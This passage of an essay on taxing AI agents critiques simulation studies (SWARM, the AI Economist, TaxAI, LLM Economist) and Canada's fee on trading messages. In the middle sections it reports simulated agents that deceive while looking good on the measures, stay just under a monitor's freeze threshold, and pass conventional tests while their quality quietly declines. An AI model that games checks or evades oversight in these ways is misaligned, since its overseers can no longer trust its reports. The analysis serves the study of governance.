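Task progress gets double weight because it is the only direct measure of the outcome. The rework term is 1 if the job needs no corrections, −0.4 after one round of them and −0.82 after two. The verification term also starts at 1 and falls each time a checker rejects the work or flags the misuse of a tool. Engagement is the change in the other agent's involvement. An S-shaped curve then converts the score into p, the probability that the interaction is beneficial:

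p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2v̂))

Suppose an agent makes good progress on a job (0.8), needs one round of corrections, passes every check and raises engagement by 0.3. The score is 0.50 and p is 0.73, which leaves a 27 percent chance that the job was harmful. A yes-or-no label would count the job as safe and omit that chance. SWARM keeps it and uses it to calculate toxicity, its main safety measure, which is the average of 1 − p over all accepted interactions.

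The curve keeps p between 0.12 and 0.88, so toxicity would be 0.12 even in a market where every job was flawless. SWARM's web page, *System-Wide Assessment of Risk in Multi-agent Systems*, treats toxicity above 0.3 as a serious problem. Most of the results below are between 0.29 and 0.34.

Toxicity measures how interactions look, which doesn't always match how harmful they are. SWARM's deceptive agents achieve almost nothing but keep engagement high and corrections low. With no task progress, no corrections, a clean record with the checkers and an engagement score of 0.8, such an agent gets a p of 0.75, slightly higher than the useful agent that needed one correction. Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge that nobody has calibrated the conversion from score to probability against human judgements. They tried other weights and found that honest agents always scored far above adversarial ones. But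 with the standard weights they report an average p of 0.098 for adversarial agents, which is below the minimum their formula allows, so that check must have used a different curve or contains an error.

### Where the tax enters the payoff

Each interaction produces an expected surplus S for the two agents and an expected external harm E:

S = p × s⁺ − (1 − p) × s⁻

E = (1 − p) × h

In the baseline scenario, a beneficial interaction yields s⁺ = 2 points, a harmful one costs the pair s⁻ = 1 point, and the harm to outsiders, h, is 2 points. The job with a p of 0.73 therefore has a surplus of 1.19 and an external harm of 0.54. The agent that proposed it (a) and the agent that accepted it (b) receive

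π_a = θS − τ − c_a − ρ_a E + w r_a

π_b = (1 − θ)S + τ − c_b − ρ_b E + w r_b

Here θ is the proposer's share of the surplus, which is one half in every scenario, and τ is a payment from the proposer to the other agent. The last term rewards reputation r with weight w. The parameter ρ is the share of the external harm that each agent must bear, and c is the total cost of governance, including the transaction tax and any audit penalties.

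If the proposer pays the other agent 0.20 points and they split a 10 percent tax on that payment equally, the proposer ends up with 0.39 points and the other agent with 0.79, leaving reputation aside. Together they have 1.17 points, compared with 1.19 without the tax, and nobody in the model receives the 0.02 taken in tax.

### Agents, scenarios and participation

Honest agents in SWARM average 0.8 on task progress and rarely need corrections. Opportunistic agents save effort, so they average 0.4, with much more variation. Adversarial agents try to do as much harm as possible, and adaptive ones behave well for a while after a freeze to restore their score. Cautious agents deal only with partners that have a clean record, and some, called reciprocators, copy their partner's last move. Threshold dancers aim for a score just inside the limit at which the system would freeze them.

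The freezes come from a circuit breaker, which suspends an agent for some time when its recent toxicity exceeds a threshold. Aiersilan and Savitt combined the agents and levers into seven scenarios:

| Scenario | Agents | Tax | Freeze threshold | Share audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3 honest, 1 opportunistic, 1 deceptive | 0% | none | none |
| Strict governance | 3 honest, 2 opportunistic, 1 deceptive, 1 adversarial | 10% | 0.35 | 25% |
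| Adaptive governance | 4 honest, 2 opportunistic, 1 adversarial | 5% | 0.70 | 10% |
| Adversarial red team | 4 honest, 2 adversarial, 2 adaptive adversarial | 5% | 0.60 | 15% |
| Misalignment sweep | 4 honest, 2 opportunistic, 2 adversarial, 1 deceptive, 1 cautious | 5% | 0.70 | 10% |
| Threshold dancer | 2 honest, 3 reciprocators, 3 threshold dancers | 5% | 0.80 | 10% |
| Collusion detection | 3 honest, 2 opportunistic, 3 adversarial | 5% | 0.60 | none |

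Each run lasts 20 epochs of 15 steps. Aiersilan and Savitt ran every scenario five times, each with a different random seed, and averaged the results.

Participation was considerably lower under strict governance and in the red-team scenario than in the baseline. In the red-team runs, after an early phase of exploitation, the safeguards locked agents out and participation fell to zero. Toxicity in that scenario was 0.308, close to the baseline's 0.300, because it is averaged over accepted interactions and so isn't affected by the market shutting down.

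### The tax sweep

Aiersilan and Savitt isolated the effect of the tax by varying its rate from 0 to 30 percent and holding everything else constant. The result at 10 percent is identical to the strict-governance scenario's, so the sweep evidently used that scenario's agents and payoffs. The estimates in the table's last column are not from the study.

| Tax rate | Toxicity | Welfare | Welfare with estimated revenue added back |
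|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.294 | 136.15 | 136 |
| 5% | 0.297 | 121.05 | 127 |
| 10% | 0.300 | 108.50 | 121 |
| 15% | 0.304 | 98.74 | 116 |
| 20% | 0.307 | 90.79 | 113 |
| 30% | 0.313 | 72.40 | 103 |

Welfare falls by 47 percent while toxicity rises slightly. Aiersilan and Savitt call the tax "a pure deadweight loss in this regime". But a deadweight loss excludes the money that a tax raises. Neither the paper nor its appendices give a formula for total welfare or mention what happens to the revenue. If welfare is the sum of the agents' payoffs, which is the natural reading, each interaction contributes

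π_a + π_b = S − (c_a + c_b) − (ρ_a + ρ_b)E + w(r_a + r_b)

The payment τ cancels out because one agent's loss is the other's gain, but the tax does not, because the simulation treats it as money destroyed. Any tax would therefore look wasteful, even if it changed no agent's behavior and paid for something useful.

The share of the fall that is tax revenue depends on what the tax applies to, and the sources disagree on this. Aiersilan and Savitt define the tax as a charge on the payment between the agents, but they don't report how large those payments are. The SWARM project page defines it as a percentage deducted from payoffs. The last column of the table uses the project page's definition, under which the 30 percent tax raises about 31 points, roughly half of the 64-point fall, and the deadweight loss is about 33 points.

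A separate run that Aiersilan and Savitt summarise fits the same reading even better. In that run, a 15 percent tax reduced welfare by 15.2 percent, from 165.1 to 140.0, while toxicity stayed between 0.31 and 0.34. If the tax was a share of payoffs, returning the revenue would have restored nearly all of the lost welfare. Aiersilan and Savitt attribute the fall to a substantial drop in the number of interactions, but on this reading such a drop could explain very little of it.

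In the main sweep, toxicity rose from 0.294 to 0.313, so the tax evidently changed which interactions took place. The rise is about twice the variation between seeds at the higher rate, so it is probably not noise. This is a little surprising, since Aiersilan and Savitt write that their agents treat the levers as "mere accounting penalties". They don't trace how the change happened, though a scripted agent can still react in a limited way if one of its fixed rules uses a quantity that the tax reduces. They acknowledge that the agents' rules for accepting or rejecting a proposal are simplified and not fully specified.

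Even a perfectly designed tax could fail by these two measures. The corrective fee on price enquiries described earlier left each remaining enquiry as harmful as before and cut the owner's gain, so SWARM would have shown unchanged toxicity and a collapse in welfare. The fee's benefit was fewer harmful acts. Detecting that benefit in SWARM would require the total harm at each tax rate, or at least the number of accepted interactions, and the published sweep includes neither.

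Still, the tax probably did more harm than good in this market. The strict scenario has higher stakes than the baseline: a beneficial interaction gives the two agents 2.5 points, while a harmful one takes 1.5 points from them and does 3 points of harm to outsiders. With no tax, the average interaction gave the two agents about 1.33 points and did 0.88 points of harm to outsiders. Preventing an average interaction therefore made society worse off, so a flat tax could help only if it mainly stopped harmful ones. The rise in toxicity suggests that it stopped interactions that were slightly better than average.

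### A charge for external harm

A charge that rises with the harm should avoid this problem. SWARM can impose such a charge through ρ, the share of the expected harm to outsiders that each agent must bear. When Aiersilan and Savitt raised ρ from 0 to 1, welfare fell from 262.14 to −67.51, while toxicity was 0.3150 at every setting. They conclude that charging agents for all of the expected harm makes the market unsustainable at this level of harm.

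The six welfare figures fit a straight line, 262.14 − 329.65ρ, to within a hundredth of a point. The same interactions took place each time, and only the amount charged changed. If any agent had turned down a deal because of the charge, or done better work to reduce it, the line would have bent and toxicity would have changed.

At ρ = 1, each of the two agents in an interaction is charged for the whole harm, so the total charge is twice the harm. The actual harm in a run is therefore half the line's slope, or about 165 points. Since the average interaction does 2 × 0.315 = 0.63 points of harm, a run has about 262 accepted interactions. Their combined surplus would be 276 points, close to the 262 points of welfare reported without the charge. Taxes or other governance costs could account for the difference.

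In this model, a corrective tax means ρ = 0.5 for each agent, which gives a welfare of 97.32. Because behaviour never changed, 97 points is also the best estimate of the market's total value to agents and outsiders in all six versions. At ρ = 0 the welfare sum leaves out the outsiders' losses, and at ρ = 1 it subtracts them twice. The fall from +262 to −67 is therefore an effect of the accounting rather than a real loss of value.

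The charge would have mattered if the agents had been able to refuse unprofitable interactions. With these payoffs, an interaction benefits the two agents if p is above one third, but it benefits society only if p is above 0.6. At ρ = 0.5, both agents would lose money on any interaction with p below 0.6 and so have reason to refuse it. At ρ = 1, they would refuse any with p below 0.71, including many that do more good than harm. SWARM's scripted agents refused nothing on these grounds, and at the highest charge they kept making deals that lost them money on average.

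The project page indirectly confirms this. It reports a "purity paradox", in which populations with only 20 percent honest agents had 55 percent higher welfare than entirely honest ones. SWARM now labels this a measurement artifact that disappears when ρ is 0.5 or more. At 0.5, the two agents' charges add up to the whole harm. Below that, the total omits some of the damage done by dishonest agents.

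### The claim that strict governance costs 40 percent of welfare

Aiersilan and Savitt report in their abstract that strict governance reduces welfare by over 40 percent without improving safety. Welfare was 181.38 in the baseline and 108.50 under strict governance, and toxicity was 0.300 in both.

The two scenarios differ in much more than governance. The strict one has seven agents instead of five, adding an opportunist and an adversary. Its interactions have larger gains and losses, more harm to outsiders and a higher weight on reputation. A difference in welfare between the markets therefore can't be attributed to the rules alone. Equal toxicity could also mean that strict rules held a more dangerous population to the baseline's level.

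The sweeps are better evidence because each changes one lever within the strict scenario. They give these results when a single lever is removed or, for the circuit breaker, loosened to a threshold of 0.80:

| Change to the strict scenario | Welfare | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 108.50 | 0.300 |
| No transaction tax | 136.15 | 0.294 |
| Circuit breaker loosened | 146.99 | 0.327 |
| No audits | 111.89 | 0.299 |
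| No decay of reputation | 117.72 | 0.292 |

The circuit breaker lowers welfare the most, by about 38 points, but it also reduces toxicity from 0.327 to 0.300, so one part of strict governance did improve measured safety, contrary to the abstract. The tax lowers welfare by about 28 points, some of which is revenue. If the four separate effects added up, the same market without any of the levers would have a welfare of 187, and strict governance would reduce it by 42 percent. That is close to the published figure, but the levers may well overlap, for example because a frozen agent pays no tax. A run of the strict population with every lever off would measure the combined effect directly, but Aiersilan and Savitt did not report one.

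Of the five breaker thresholds tested, only 0.35 separated the agents well. At 0.20, welfare was only 38.21 and toxicity rose to 0.335. Honest agents have an average toxicity of about 0.26, according to the paper's appendix, so that threshold probably froze them along with everyone else. At 0.50, the breaker caught too little, and toxicity was 0.333. The results at 0.65 and 0.80 were identical, presumably because no agent reached either threshold. A regulator who didn't already know the agents' typical scores would have had trouble finding the right threshold.

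Audits had almost no effect. Raising the share of audited interactions from 0 to 50 percent reduced welfare by 5 points and left toxicity practically unchanged. Aiersilan and Savitt suggest that deterrence may already be complete at low audit rates, or that the penalties are too weak. A simpler explanation is that rule-based agents cannot be deterred, which they list as a limitation. The result is therefore very weak evidence of how audits would affect agents that adjust their behavior to avoid fines.

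In these runs, welfare was highest and toxicity lowest when agents kept their full reputation from one epoch to the next. Aiersilan and Savitt think that reputation decay demotivates cooperative agents, but scripted agents can't be demotivated. Part of the effect on welfare may arise because reputation is a term in the payoff.

### Threshold dancers

The scenario with threshold dancers had the highest welfare, 354.80, and a toxicity of 0.353. It failed the study's success criteria, which include a limit on toxicity, with every seed. Aiersilan and Savitt say it shows the weakness of a fixed limit, because an agent that knows the limit can stay just inside it and do steady damage without triggering a freeze. They recommend responses that grow with the risk.

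Leaving out the harm also partly explains the high welfare. This scenario has eight agents and the baseline has five, with the same payoffs per interaction. With dancers in the market, the average interaction at the reported toxicity gives the two agents 0.94 points and harms outsiders by 0.71, so society gains 0.24. In the baseline, society gains 0.50. If welfare subtracted this harm, and ignoring reputation and governance costs, it would be about 89 points in the dancers' market and 82 in the baseline, even though the dancers' market has three more agents.

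The evidence that the dancers stayed just below the limit is weaker than their name suggests. Aiersilan and Savitt write that these agents operate just below a freeze threshold of about 0.35, but that is the threshold in the strict scenario. The threshold in the dancers' own scenario is 0.80, which is loose enough that an agent would not need much skill to avoid a freeze. Agents operating just below a limit are a real problem, and Tomašev and colleagues expect capable agents to do this, but this scenario mostly shows that a lax threshold permits a lot.

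A second experiment gives stronger evidence against pass-or-fail tests. Over 20 epochs and 579 interactions, a simulated agent that optimised itself cut its costs by 98 percent while the quality of its work declined in stages. It still passed every conventional test, including its acceptance rate and benchmark scores. The continuous measures, such as the trend in toxicity and the variation in quality, each detected the decline. This agent did change its behaviour, but it did so to cut costs, and the experiment involved no tax.

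### Runs with agents that can respond

Aiersilan and Savitt also connected SWARM to language models, which can in principle weigh a cost before they act. In one set of runs, agents based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, ran in Concordia, a software library for simulating social situations. They made 305 proposals, eight times as many as the scripted agents, with nearly the same payoffs (0.544 and 0.551) and an average p of 0.75. The scoring therefore works on interactions between language models, but the runs did not compare tax rates, so they do not show how such models react to a tax.

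The same is true of two other experiments. Aiersilan and Savitt instructed Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to behave badly in 54 multi-agent episodes. None of 19 comparisons showed a significant deterioration after correction for the number of tests, but with so few episodes, a moderate effect could easily have been missed. Agents explicitly told to be safe scored slightly worse on toxicity because the scoring software rated their cautious language as uncooperative.

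In the other experiment, GPT-4o mini traded in a market with deceptive participants and turned down about 73 of 80 opportunities. Aiersilan and Savitt interpret this as a rational response to adverse selection, in which bad goods drive out good ones. The model may also have been reluctant to trade in any market, and distinguishing the two explanations would require a comparison with an honest market. Either way, an agent that refuses nine deals in ten before any tax applies leaves little activity for a tax to discourage. All of these models are at least two generations old, and Aiersilan and Savitt say that limited budgets kept the samples too small for general conclusions.

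In an additional run, Aiersilan and Savitt used Mesa, a standard toolkit for simulating populations of agents, to combine the charge for external harm with a threshold for accepting deals that adapts over time. At ρ = 1, toxicity was 34 percent lower than with a fixed threshold, and welfare was 137 percent higher. They also report that welfare recovers substantially when agents can learn to improve their work after a rejection. They attribute the earlier collapse to the agents' inability to adapt rather than to anything inherent in charging for harm.

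That conclusion is sound, but the size of the improvement is hard to interpret. At ρ = 1, the unresponsive market was making deals at a loss, so almost any rule that rejected the worst of them would have raised welfare a lot. A percentage gain is also ambiguous when the starting value may be negative, as it was in the main sweep. More importantly, both markets faced the same charge, so the result measures how much adaptive acceptance helps under a charge. A regulator would want to know how much the charge itself helps when agents can adapt. The adaptive version did better at every level of ρ, which suggests that some of the improvement comes from rejecting bad deals and would appear without any charge.

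No outside group appears to have replicated the SWARM sweeps. The project's own software page describes further runs in 11 scenarios, where markets collapsed once adversarial agents made up between 37.5 and 50 percent of the population. Adjusting the governance levers delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, and the project considers collusion detection the critical lever. The project also says that transaction taxes reduce exploitation but also reduce welfare. The published tax sweep supports only the claim about welfare, since toxicity rose with the tax rate.

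The closest later work by other researchers is Ng and Shen's *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), which simulates a market of 18 agents based on the language model DeepSeek-V3. The agents specialise in different goods and have to trade within a limited network. Ng and Shen investigate which formal mechanisms, added to free communication, stop self-interested agents from cheating one another to the point where trade breaks down, and how well those mechanisms withstand attack. Unlike SWARM's scripted agents, theirs can decide for themselves whether to cooperate. But the study does not test SWARM's tax results, and its market differs too much from SWARM's for a direct comparison.

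## Simulations in which agents learn to respond to taxes

A learning agent changes its behaviour when its rewards change, so a tax can alter what it does. SWARM's scripted agents, by contrast, kept making deals after a charge had made those deals loss-making. The agents in the simulations below can respond to a tax by working less, spending less or earning at a different time. Nearly all of them represent people who pay income tax, and none of the studies taxes exchanges between AI agents, but these studies are the closest available evidence on how software adapts to a tax.

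### Two levels of learning

The older simulations use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. In two-level learning, the agents learn how much to work and trade under the current taxes, and a planner learns which tax rates to set. The agents' reward is their income after tax minus the effort of earning it, and the planner's reward is some measure of how well the whole society does.

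When the tax planner and the agents learn at the same time, each learns from conditions that the other is about to change. Suppose the planner raises the top rate from 30 to 60 percent. The agents work as before, because they have no experience of the new rate. Revenue from the top bracket doubles, the planner redistributes it, and its reward rises, so it learns to favor high rates. Over many more rounds, the most skilled agent learns that its last hours of work earn too little after tax to be worth the effort, and it stops working them. Total income and the planner's reward both fall. The planner cuts the rate again, but the agents have now learned to work little, so for a while low taxes seem to go with low output.

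The journal version of *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) shows the planner's reward swinging widely early in training, despite two measures to steady it. The first is a curriculum. Agents start without taxes or labour costs, because unskilled agents facing both may lose on almost everything they try and learn to do nothing. Labour costs come in gradually, then taxes. The second measure adds randomness to the learners' choices. The planner sets highly random tax rates at first, so the agents experience a wide range of taxes before it starts to optimise.

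### The AI Economist

The simulated world in that research is a small map on which agents gather wood and stone, trade them for coins and build houses, which also earn coins. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, describe runs with four or ten agents over ten tax years of 100 steps each. The agents are small neural networks, not language models. They differ in building skill, which the planner cannot see. The planner sets a tax rate for each income bracket, and the revenue goes back to all agents in equal shares. An agent with C coins that has done L units of labour has the utility

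U = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

where η determines how quickly extra coins lose their value as the agent gets richer.

One of the planner's two goals is equality times productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, rescaled so that equality is 0 when one agent owns everything. If three agents hold 100 coins each and a fourth holds 500, equality is 0.5 and the score is 0.5 × 800 = 400. Suppose a tax discourages the fourth agent from working, and the total falls to 700, but the others end up with 150 coins each and the fourth with 250. Equality rises to about 0.86 and the score to 600. The planner's alternative goal is the average of the agents' utilities, with more weight on those who earn less.

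The main comparison was with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez for the best tax rate at a given income:

rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

G is the value society places on an extra coin for people above that income, and a describes how quickly the number of people falls as income rises among high earners. The elasticity, e, is the percentage by which income rises when people keep 1 percent more of each additional coin. The tax rate should be lower when people respond more strongly to taxes.

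In a simple test economy where 100 agents each made a single decision, the learned taxes matched the Saez schedule. In the building world with four agents, equality times productivity was 12 percent higher under the learned taxes than under the Saez schedule, and weighted utility was 8 percent higher. With ten agents, the gains were 8.6 and 2 percent. The comparison favored the Saez schedule, because Zheng and colleagues tried many elasticities and kept the one that gave it the best result.

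That search also showed why the formula performed poorly. The elasticity estimated in the usual way, from incomes and taxes, was about 0.87, but the Saez schedule worked best with a value of around 3. If G is 0.4 and a is 2, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a tax rate of 26 percent, and an elasticity of 3 gives 9 percent. Much of the gap arises because the formula treats each person's response as independent. In the simulation, when the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins rose, the best builder bought less wood and stone, and prices fell. This reduced the earnings of the two least skilled agents, even though they never earned enough to pay the higher rate. In the Rotterdam chain, likewise, a tax that made the consultant's agent sell fewer reports would also reduce the chart-drawing agent's orders.

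Under the learned tax schedule, incomes were in the top bracket, above 510 coins, 92 percent less often than under the other tax systems, and in the bracket just below it at least 64 percent more often. With no tax, productivity was highest and equality lowest. An early version of the research, *The AI Economist* (2020), also reports that a learned tax policy worked in experiments with human participants without being readjusted for them.

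### Shifting income to pay less tax

Agents with high incomes also learned to bunch their income into some years and earn little in others, so they paid less tax than they would have on the same total spread evenly.

Suppose, using invented rates, that the tax is 60 percent on income between 40 and 160 coins and 10 percent on everything else. This is a simplified form of the learned schedule, whose rates were also highest in the middle. An agent that earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 76 coins a year, or 152 in total. If it earns nothing in the first year and 320 in the second, it pays 92. The agents learned this strategy in training without being programmed to use it, because they could choose when to build and the schedule made uneven earning profitable.

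Whether uneven earnings reduce the total tax depends on the schedule. With a rate of 10 percent up to 160 coins and 40 percent above, the even earner would pay 32 coins over the two years and the uneven one 80. Consistent with this, Zheng and colleagues did not observe the behaviour under a version of the US federal income tax, whose rates rise with income. They call the behaviour tax gaming rather than evasion, because agents could not hide income from the planner. The learned taxes beat Saez's despite the gaming because the planner kept adapting to it.

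### TaxAI and competing governments

The AI Economist's building world had at most ten agents, and they did not choose between saving and spending. *TaxAI* (Mi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023; published at a conference in 2024) presented a simulator with up to 10,000 households that choose how much to work and save. The government taxes income, wealth and consumption, and the starting conditions come from a 2022 survey of American household finances.

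Mi and colleagues compared seven learning methods with two conventional approaches. In a test with 100 households and a planner that aimed for welfare, based on the households' utility, the best method scored 3,722 on welfare and produced 2.8 million units of output per person. Another method produced 17 million units per person but scored only 1,945. A tax system can therefore score very well on one measure and only moderately on the other, even with the same rules and households.

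The paper also reports "tax evasion behavior", because households trained with one of the methods paid less tax than households that acted at random or followed a conventional optimiser. But households in TaxAI cannot conceal anything. The trained households paid less because they worked and consumed less, which may be largely because work is unpleasant in the model. The paper also compared kinds of household rather than tax rates. This is weaker evidence of avoidance than the income shifting in the AI Economist, where the tax saving was measured against spreading the same income evenly.

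Agents can also respond to a tax by moving their capital elsewhere. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates several governments that each tax capital while their households adapt. Capital leaves a place in proportion to how far its tax exceeds the average. If the proportion is one half, a rate 10 points above average drives out 5 percent of the capital in each period. This movement follows a fixed equation, so only the governments and households learn. Each government has to learn while its rivals are also changing their policies, so Guo and colleagues introduce the competition gradually to keep training stable. With two groups, their method gave 4.1 percent more output and 5 percent less income inequality than a standard learning method. Those gains reflect the quality of the training and don't measure the effect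 of tax competition.

### Language models in the role of taxpayers

An agent based on a language model can adapt without retraining if the software puts the results of its earlier choices into the prompt. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this method with 100 simulated workers, all run on Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model also used in SWARM. Each worker had a skill level drawn from American income data and a short biography, such as an entrepreneur who resents high taxes. Workers chose to work between 0 and 100 hours a week. Another copy of the model acted as planner and could move each of seven tax rates by up to 20 points once per tax year. The revenue went back to the workers in equal shares. Welfare was the sum of the workers' utilities, each divided by that worker's income before tax.

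The planner's final schedule gave 93 percent more welfare than the 2024 US federal rates. The schedule that the paper labels Saez, found by a systematic search around the planner's solution, gave 114 percent more. The Saez formula also beat the planner in a simpler version with three brackets. According to the abstract, the planner improved on Saez, but in the results it fell 10 to 35 percent short.

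The 93 percent is hard to interpret as a gain from better taxes, because the model in the seven-bracket version also used each worker's biography to judge whether the worker was satisfied with the tax system. Dissatisfaction carried a penalty large enough to halve a worker's utility. In one worker's record, almost the whole penalty disappeared as the planner revised its rates. Some of the improvement therefore came from setting taxes that the model judged the workers to be satisfied with.

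Lengthening the tax year, the number of steps between tax changes, from 8 to 128 raised the planner's result from 62 to 90 percent of the best attainable welfare. Doubling it again to 256 steps brought no further gain. The planner had about 39 tax years in the 8-step version and about 23 in the 256-step version, so the better result did not require more attempts. Workers needed up to 120 steps to settle after each change, and a planner that changed taxes sooner was judging them by behaviour that was still changing.

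It is less clear how much the workers responded on their own, because the prompts summarised the effects of earlier choices and included advice, for instance that a worker whose utility dropped after working less should work more. The share of workers in each bracket before tax also stayed stable, so the changes in hours were too small or too scattered to move many workers between brackets.

*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) let language models make more of the decisions. A Qwen model ran 50 households, deciding each month how much each would work and consume and reviewing past decisions every quarter. Over 120 months, a language model that reset the tax rates achieved a higher product of equality and average wealth than the Saez formula, US federal rates or no tax, though it had no clear lead in the first 40 months. Unlike in the AI Economist, the untaxed economy had the lowest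 productivity. Its unemployment exceeded 10 percent, compared with 2 to 5 percent under the three tax systems.

One likely reason the results differ is that prices and wages in this economy fall when households buy too little, so redistribution can support demand, whereas in the AI Economist a tax mainly weakens the incentive to work. Simulations with responsive agents therefore differ even on whether a tax raises or lowers output.

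### An agent that decides for someone else

In all these simulations, whoever decides how much to work also does the work and pays the tax. In *Welfare-Opaque Income*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) instead had five language models choose the weekly hours of a person who would do the work and pay the tax. The models chose from 27 options, at five wage levels and with tax rates of 10, 20 and 35 percent. Each of the 4,500 runs was a single decision, so the models could respond to the tax but not learn from experience. The prompt listed a score for every option, calculated as weekly income after tax and transfers, minus fatigue, minus half of any shortfall below $400. At the median wage, the fourth of the five levels, the highest-scoring option was 42.5 hours under the lowest tax, 40 under the middle one and 37.5 under the highest.

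As personal assistants with instructions to maximise the score, the models chose the best option in all 450 runs, so their hours fell exactly as the tax required. Zhang and colleagues then added a second objective to the prompt, a platform's wish for more completed work. The models reacted very differently over 720 runs each:

| Model | Chose more hours than best | Chose fewer | Chose the best option | Average difference in hours |
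|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 9 | 0 | 711 | +0.03 |
| DeepSeek | 21 | 15 | 684 | −0.07 |
| GLM | 20 | 65 | 635 | −0.70 |
| GPT-mini | 196 | 11 | 513 | +1.54 |
| Qwen | 132 | 92 | 496 | +0.15 |

For the worst-paid worker, the platform's objective reversed GPT-mini's response to the tax. The best choice was 35 hours at tax rates of 10 and 20 percent, and 32.5 hours at 35 percent. Adding the reported deviations to these figures gives GPT-mini's average choices, which were 38.9 hours at 10 percent, 41.9 at 20 percent and 42.4 at 35 percent. A regulator who raised the tax to reduce this worker's hours would have increased them instead. Zhang and colleagues think the models may have given extra weight to the worker's unmet needs, which disappeared only at 45 hours.

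The assistants' near-perfect compliance also depended on seeing the printed scores. In a separate test, the models picked the best option in all 89 valid answers when they saw the scores, but in only 26 of 90 when they saw the formula and had to calculate the scores themselves. Claude gave 18 of the 26 correct answers and made no mistakes. When the models saw only the underlying figures, with no formula, they picked the researchers' preferred option 3 times in 89, which is unsurprising because nobody had told them how to weigh income against fatigue. A tax is more likely to influence an agent if the software shows the agent the price with tax included than if the agent has to calculate it from a tax schedule.

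Delegation also changes how a response to a tax affects welfare. Someone who chooses their own hours stops when the last hour earns about as much as it costs them in effort, say $10. If a slightly higher tax leads them to drop that hour, they lose almost nothing apart from the tax itself. If an agent serving a platform has pushed the worker to a point where the last hour earns $10 but costs $14 in effort, a tax that removes that hour leaves the worker $4 better off. If the agent is too cautious and the last hour costs only $6 in effort, removing it leaves the worker $4 worse off. Zhang and colleagues prove that data on incomes and their response to taxes cannot distinguish these three cases, so evaluating the tax requires information about what the agent was trying to achieve.

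### From simulated workers to deployed agents

A deployed agent doesn't need leisure and doesn't benefit when coins are distributed more equally among programs. The 8, 12 and 93 percent gains depend on preferences for leisure and equality, so they can't be used to estimate how much a tax on agents would achieve. The studies also don't measure external harm, the main reason for a corrective tax.

The finding that behaviour responds to the tax schedule still holds, provided the agent's reward falls when it pays tax. Reinforcement learning doesn't require the agent to value leisure. If the Rotterdam consultant rewards the agent for the number of reports it delivers, a tax may change nothing until the consultant notices the bill and rewrites the instructions.

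Even a model that handles money competently may respond weakly to financial incentives. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026), 100 language-model agents earned wages and ran businesses in a simulated Nepalese town. The study did not test a tax. A twelvefold difference in tourist arrivals produced a 4.6-fold difference in business revenue, but the agents changed the prices of only 0.3 percent of menu items. Sellers like these would probably absorb a sales tax rather than pass it on to buyers, at least at first. Replacing the language model changed every outcome that Regmi and colleagues measured, so a tax rate tuned to one model's behaviour could be wrong after an upgrade.

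Software agents should also learn to avoid taxes without being programmed to, because this requires only a reward that counts the tax and some legal way to pay less. With a fixed charge of 25 cents per exchange, for example, an agent that buys data every hour could save most of the tax by paying its supplier once a day. Real agents would probably find more ways to avoid tax than the simulated ones did. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the AI Economist's advantage over other tax systems depends on the assumption that agents respond only with actions built into the model. Its agents could move, gather, trade and build, but they could not misreport income, leave for another market or split into several identities, as software agents might.

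## What happened when automated stock traders were taxed

Several countries have charged firms for the trades or messages that their fast trading programs send to stock markets. Unlike simulated taxpayers, these firms could respond however they liked, for instance by rewriting the programs, trading elsewhere or stopping. These charges are the closest real cases to the micro-tax on agents that Tomašev and colleagues propose.

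A high-frequency trader is a firm whose software places, changes and cancels orders within fractions of a second. Many of these firms are market makers, which offer to buy a share at, say, $20.00 and sell it at $20.02. If others accept both offers, the firm earns the difference, called the spread. Other investors pay the spread, so a wider one makes trading more expensive. Researchers also measure depth, the number of shares on offer at the quoted prices, and volatility, the size of price movements. These measures describe how well a market works for its traders but don't capture external harm, so none of the studies below can show whether a charge was set at the right level.

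### Canada's fee per message

In April 2012, Canada's market regulator began charging a fee on every message to an exchange, including each new order, change and cancellation, to recover part of its surveillance costs. Until then it had charged only for trading volume. The fee came to about $0.00022 per message, plus 5.5 cents per trade. *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2013) compared trading in 248 Canadian stocks in the months before and after the change. Of 3,516 trader accounts, 94 heavy senders produced 82 percent of all messages and mostly acted as market makers.

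| | March 2012 | April 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per day, all traders | 20.0 million | 14.6 million |
| Heavy senders' share of messages | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| Heavy senders' share of the value traded | 18.3% | 18.8% |
| Quoted spread, cents per $100 | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| Large institutions' same-day return on immediate orders, cents per $100 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Small investors' same-day return on all orders, cents per $100 | −3.9 | −6.4 |

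The heavy senders cut their messages by about 31 percent by updating their prices less often, but kept their share of trading. A market maker whose prices are out of date when news arrives sells for too little or pays too much, and has to widen the spread to cover that risk. The spread small investors paid on immediate orders didn't change significantly, but prices moved against them more often when they left an offer standing. Volatility rose slightly, though Malinova and colleagues did not test whether the fee was responsible.

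The fee looks too small to have caused such a strong reaction. The average heavy sender sent 250,000 messages and made 5,000 trades a day, so the message fee cost it about $55 a day, or roughly one cent per trade. For a typical standing order of 200 shares, the exchange paid a rebate of more than 60 cents once the order was filled. Malinova and colleagues think traders reacted strongly because they were uncertain about the fee. Each trader's bill depended on everyone else's messages, nobody published the total, and the first bills arrived in May. The 31 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of how traders respond to a price they know.

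The study also has no untaxed comparison group, so its estimate of the fee's effect would include the effects of anything else that changed in Canada that April. Malinova and colleagues knew of no such change, and message traffic in the United States did not fall similarly. *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (2019) later estimated that high-frequency traders' messages fell by about 20 percent.

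### Italy's charges on cancelled orders

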